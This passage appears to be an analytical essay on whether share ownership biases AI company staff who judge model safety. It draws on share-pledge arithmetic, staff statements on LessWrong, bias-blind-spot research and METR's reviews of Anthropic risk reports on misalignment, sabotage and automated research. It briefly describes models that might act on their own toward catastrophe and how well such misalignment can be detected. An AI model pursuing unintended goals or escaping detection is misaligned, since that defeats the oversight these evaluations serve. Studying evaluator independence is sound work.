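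The match changes the incentives. Suppose an employee has $40 million in shares and pledges a quarter of them. The table shows how much each party loses if the share price then falls by 25%.

| Arrangement | Loss to the employee | Loss to the employee's charities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $10 million | none | $10 million |
| Pledge without a match | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
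| Pledge with a 1-for-1 match | $7.5 million | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| Pledge with a 3-for-1 match | $7.5 million | $10 million | $17.5 million |

If an employee values a donated dollar as much as one they keep, joining the donation-matching programme at the higher rate increases their stake in the share price by 75%. The most committed staff are the most likely to value donations this way, and the longest-serving staff get the largest match.

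The company's own charity adds to the effect. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share and would be worth more than $40 billion. Each $1 rise in the share price already adds about $1.6 billion to the combined value of the fund, the staff pledges and the matches, excluding the founders' pledges. An evaluator who wants to reduce poverty can use the daily share price to see how much good a successful release would do.

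### Which incentives a pledge removes

An evaluator who keeps a pledge to give away most of their shares has less reason to fear being poorer, because the money from those shares can't buy them a house or secure their family's future.

Donors who have pledged their shares still want them to be worth a lot, because the causes they support now depend on the shares' value. They also still have their standing as major philanthropists to protect, and they still feel loyalty to colleagues who have pledged nothing. Generosity and self-interest can lead to the same decision, as with the executives who gave stock just before its price fell.

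Donated shares remain a financial stake until they are sold, so a fund that sells them at once and holds cash no longer gains from the company's next release. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, but their causes still benefit from a higher price as long as the nonprofit holds the shares. An AI company could encourage faster sales by exempting donated shares from the lock-up or by matching donations in cash. Anthropic matches donations in stock, perhaps to avoid spending cash.

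### The employees nobody wrote about

Journalists and lawyers uncovered most of these cases, and they weren't looking for typical employees. Suppose 2% of staff would give up most of their wealth over a safety concern. At a company with 5,300 people, that is 106 employees, enough for years of news stories about sacrifice, but the other 98% would still make nearly all the decisions. The unflattering cases are just as selective. Brockman's journal became public because someone sued him, and Musk's lawyers chose which lines to read aloud. Other founders may have written worse things or never thought about money.

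Departures can also make the average view inside the company more relaxed without anyone changing their mind. If the most worried evaluators resign, a survey of the remaining staff would find more confidence in the models, partly because of who had left. The people who stay may be less worried because they hold more unvested shares, because they know more, or because they were calmer to begin with.

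The largest gap in this evidence is whether shares bias what staff believe. Kokotajlo knew what he was giving up when he refused, so his choice left evidence. If shares lead an evaluator to sincerely talk themselves into approving a model, even their private journal won't show the bias.

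## What AI staff say about their own bias, and how outsiders' judgements compare

A few AI staff have said publicly how much they think their shares influence them. The most detailed discussion took place in November 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI researchers. Joe Carlsmith had posted there about why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. Adam Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity in a company whose models he might one day judge unsafe.

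### Why Carlsmith took the equity

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and described two ways it could do harm. Owning shares could distort his view of the evidence, or he could see the evidence clearly and still prefer what was good for shareholders. He thought refusing the shares would do much to prevent both.

He decided to take the shares anyway, because the sum was "enough that I don't turn it down casually". He could donate some of the money, but he also wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He said he would keep thinking about the decision and might give them up later.

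This answer counts against the idea that commitment to a mission makes money unimportant. Carlsmith believes AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and he still gave weight to his own finances. His answer is weaker evidence about whether money stops influencing people once they are wealthy, because he was just joining the company and his shares had not vested.

He planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or cope with a collapse in its shares. He had also published his main views on AI before he joined, so readers can check whether they change. But he declined to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', since he might learn something at Anthropic. If they do, readers will struggle to tell whether he has learned something or become biased.

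### An employee who thinks equity hardly matters

Drake Thomas, who worked on the early stage of model training at Anthropic, said in the discussion that equity had little effect on his decisions. He gave several reasons, some much better than others.

He had found it easy to pledge half his shares to charity, but the company matched such pledges. If he qualified for the three-for-one rate, each share he pledged sent four to charity, so the pledge shows only that he values a donated dollar at least a quarter as much as one he keeps. He also expected to donate most of the other half, which the company would not match. Donating those shares would be better evidence, but he had not yet had a chance to sell any.

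Thomas added that if equity influenced him, he would put more effort into reducing his tax. This is a fair sign that he does not think about money much, although plenty of people who want money also make little effort to reduce their tax. He believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier share sales to exercise more options, because tax rules made this a powerful way to increase their later donations. If so, some of the most generous staff tied more of their money to Anthropic's share price.

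Thomas accepted that pledged money can bias a person, but pointed out that his colleagues planned to give far more than he could to similar causes. Without shares of his own, he said, he would still have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The share figures support his estimate. An employee with an average holding who pledges half of it at the three-for-one rate sends about a million shares to charity, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly 1.6 billion shares in the company's charitable fund, staff pledges and matches combined. However, this shows only that paying Thomas in cash would leave his altruistic incentive in place. That incentive could still be large, and a company that wanted to avoid it would need an evaluator who does not favour those causes.

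Thomas had also argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, and doubted that he had ever thought about his shares while making those arguments. The arguments themselves are better evidence than his memory of what he was thinking, but nobody knows how often he would have made them without shares, and an internal argument rarely moves the share price. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Thomas agreed that outsiders could reasonably doubt him.

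He thought his social surroundings biased him far more than equity did. He may well be right, but his colleagues own the same shares. If equity makes each of them slightly more optimistic, it also shapes the opinions he hears every day. Taking away one employee's shares would then do little to reduce his bias, but paying everyone in cash might reduce it a lot.

In another comment, Thomas suggested that Anthropic's leaders might report things selectively, in their own favour, without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. He blamed social pressure rather than money. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning describes the same process, and it also applies to ordinary employees and to bias caused by owning shares.

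### Holden Karnofsky's family stake

Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president and a cofounder of Anthropic. In 2024 he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was moving to the think tank. A reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he would do anything about it.

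Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to part with all her shares. The decision was hers, and the shares carried voting rights that could affect how the company was run. He also argued that selling them would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He called the conflict significant, said it would continue, and left readers to decide how to weigh it.

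Karnofsky is right that his marriage would remain a conflict of interest, but a stake like the roughly $20 billion that each cofounder kept after the 2026 listing can add to it. He also said that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all. This is hard for anyone to judge about their own proposals, because rules that bind every company can help the leading ones stay ahead.

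By October 2025, Karnofsky was helping to assess Anthropic's models. He co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with three others. It found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

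### Why people overlook their own bias

Psychologists call the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself the bias blind spot. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, reproduced it in three experiments with 969 people. Pronin, in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, argues that it arises mainly because people look inside themselves for signs of bias, although bias usually works without their noticing, and because they are convinced that they see things as they are.

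The experiments in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) support the first of these. Participants gave more weight to their thoughts than to their behaviour when judging whether they themselves were biased, but not when judging other people. Thomas's observation that he never thinks about his shares is the kind of evidence that people trust too much when judging themselves.

Doctors show a similar pattern. In *Of principles and pens* (2001), Steinman and colleagues surveyed 105 trainee doctors in one American hospital programme. Of these, 61% said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. Every trainee who considered free pens or conference lunches inappropriate had accepted such gifts.

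Later surveys found a similar pattern. *Attitudes of medical students on conflict of interest* surveyed students and trainee doctors in France and South Korea. In France, only 2.4% expected a gift to influence their own prescribing, while 87.9% said that conflicts of interest can bias prescribing. In South Korea, the figures were 8.2% and 75.8%. All 15 studies in *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* found that doctors tend to think company representatives influence their colleagues but not themselves.

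These answers could all be true. If 61% of doctors really were immune to the influence of gifts, each of them could truthfully say that gifts influence other doctors. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) considers the possibility that some people who claim to be less biased than others are right. Prescribing records can show that doctors who accept meals prescribe more on average, but not which doctors the meals influenced. *Deep Professionalism* (Sah, 2024) points out that treatment decisions vary too much for anyone to measure bias in a single physician. A doctor who is wrong about being immune therefore never finds out, and neither would someone who evaluates AI.

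Outsiders are more suspicious than insiders. In *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians*, 56.2% of the public thought restaurant meals from drug companies influenced doctors' prescribing, compared with 10.5% of doctors. The many studies linking payments to prescribing suggest that doctors underestimate the effect of a meal, though the public may overestimate it.

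### When dedication makes people overconfident

Sah argues that a strong sense of professionalism can make bias worse. Professionals who trust themselves to resist influence accept conflicts of interest more readily, as a study of 400 managers found, and then check themselves less. An AI employee who trusts their commitment to the mission could likewise see no reason to refuse equity or to ask a colleague without shares to repeat their work.

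People can also feel that they have earned a benefit. In *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, Lexchin (2026) describes an experiment on trainee doctors' attitudes to company gifts. Without prompting, about 22% found the gifts acceptable. The figure exceeded 60% when researchers first reminded trainees of their long hours, low pay and debts and hinted that these might justify accepting gifts. Yet most trainees rejected that justification when asked about it. AI staff who gave up other careers for the mission may feel entitled to their shares in the same way.

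Scientific training does not seem to solve the problem either. The scientists surveyed in *Biases in ecological research* thought bias was much less likely in their own studies than in other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers.

*Bias in bias recognition* (Wang and Jeon, 2020) reports three studies in which people attributed more bias to others than to themselves, but the difference faded when they made predictions about both at the same time. An AI company could ask evaluators to estimate, on the same page, how much $40 million in shares would sway a typical colleague and how much it would sway them. More honest answers would not remove the bias, but they might make evaluators more willing to accept an outside check.

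### How much a denial is worth

A denial of bias is useful evidence only if biased people are less likely to make it than unbiased people. Suppose that owning shares has biased half of a company's evaluators. If 80% of the biased evaluators and 90% of the unbiased ones would say that their shares don't affect them, hearing this from one evaluator lowers the chance that they are biased only from 50% to 47%.

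Someone who deliberately softens a report for money knows they are doing it. If an anonymous survey could get all but 30% of such people to admit it, a staff member's denial would lower the chance that they had done it from 50% to 25%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why self-reports deserve some weight as evidence about deliberate choices and very little as evidence about whether beliefs are biased.

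An admission such as Carlsmith's or Karnofsky's is more credible than a denial, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Sah recommends that doctors with industry ties say, "It is unknown how much I've been influenced." Disclosure can also backfire, according to Lexchin, because people who disclose a conflict of interest may then feel freer to give biased advice, and listeners may trust them more for their honesty.

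Staff can also make their warnings more believable by giving up their shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over AI safety in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. This counters the claim that warnings about AI are advertising for powerful products. His resignation doesn't show that his former colleagues are biased, because people who resign in protest differ from those who stay in other ways besides what they own.

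Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whose warnings are most convincing. One suggested that a company's employees may find a warning more convincing from someone who would lose money along with them. That gives safety staff a reason to keep some shares, though keeping them would help only if the staff could still recognise the danger.

### The fear of a permanent underclass

In June 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Jasmine Sun, a journalist who had talked at length, off the record, with researchers at frontier AI companies. She had asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all said they had no idea. Most people Sun knew in the industry expected AI to destroy huge numbers of jobs within a few years.

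The researchers' motives for building AI anyway included optimism about its benefits and a belief that nobody could stop it. Some also wanted to secure their own future in case AI created a "permanent underclass" of people who own little and can no longer earn a living.

This fear makes shares more valuable to the person who owns them. Suppose a new employee has $2 million in shares and expects future pay worth $5 million today. If the shares halve in value, the employee loses a seventh of their combined shares and future pay. If they expect AI to make their work worthless, they are left with only the shares, and the same fall takes half of their wealth. The loss of utility is then 4.5 times as large at γ = 1 and 21 times as large at γ = 2. The effect is smaller for richer staff. For someone with $44 million, removing the same future pay increases the utility lost from a $10 million fall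 by only about an eighth at γ = 1.

Other expectations about AI would weaken the financial motive. Money will matter less if AI makes most goods very cheap or governments share out the gains, and Sun said that many researchers in San Francisco like the idea of a universal basic income. People who think AI may kill them also have little reason to save a lot for retirement.

Sun did not choose a random sample or report how many researchers held each view. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of frontier AI staff about risk, so the best available numbers come from petitions. More than 1,350 employees signed a statement calling for an international effort to build tools for managing the pace of AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. That figure includes only people who agreed with the statement, and they asked for tools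 rather than an immediate halt, which would cost them money.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews let readers compare the judgements of a company whose staff own its shares with those of outsiders. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as low, up from the company's previous rating of very low.

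In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with the new rating as their best guess. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Anthropic had argued that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

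If the risk is rated low because the models are weak, the rating may not hold for a much stronger model. If safeguards and training keep the risk low, the company has a better case for continuing. Shareholders would prefer the second explanation, but so would the people who designed the safeguards, even if they owned no shares.

In November, METR turned to the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from models covered by the August report was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

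In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

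The private version shows that Anthropic knew how close the figure was, so biased beliefs cannot easily explain why the public version differs. The company chose to give the public a more reassuring summary, possibly for financial reasons, though people also simplify when they write for the public.

METR then estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The insiders' private estimate was therefore close to METR's, although METR relied on the company's data and covered a slightly later period.

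It is also unclear which answer a shareholder would want. Anthropic's business depends on this kind of speed-up, so a high figure could raise the share price while alarming safety researchers.

### Why the comparison can't isolate equity

Insiders and outsiders differ in much more than whether they own company shares. For the October review, METR's staff read only Anthropic's internal report, whose authors worked with the models every day. For the November assessment, METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. Even so, METR says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them.

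The two groups also have different jobs. Staff writing a company's risk report have to reach a conclusion and defend it, while reviewers look for gaps. They may also disagree about methods. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered an earlier Anthropic report, questioned a survey Anthropic had relied on, because METR had previously found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

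METR is not a neutral judge either. It took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an auditor with such ties might have to step aside. These ties could make METR too lenient, but people who make a career of looking for dangers in AI may be quicker than others to see them.

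A better test would compare people who do the same job at the same company but own very different amounts of equity. Share grants could provide a natural experiment, because two evaluators hired a few months apart, before and after a jump in the company's valuation, may have similar skills and attitudes but very different wealth. If a company recorded such evaluators' judgements of the same test results before they discussed them, researchers could check whether the richer ones tended to find the models safer.
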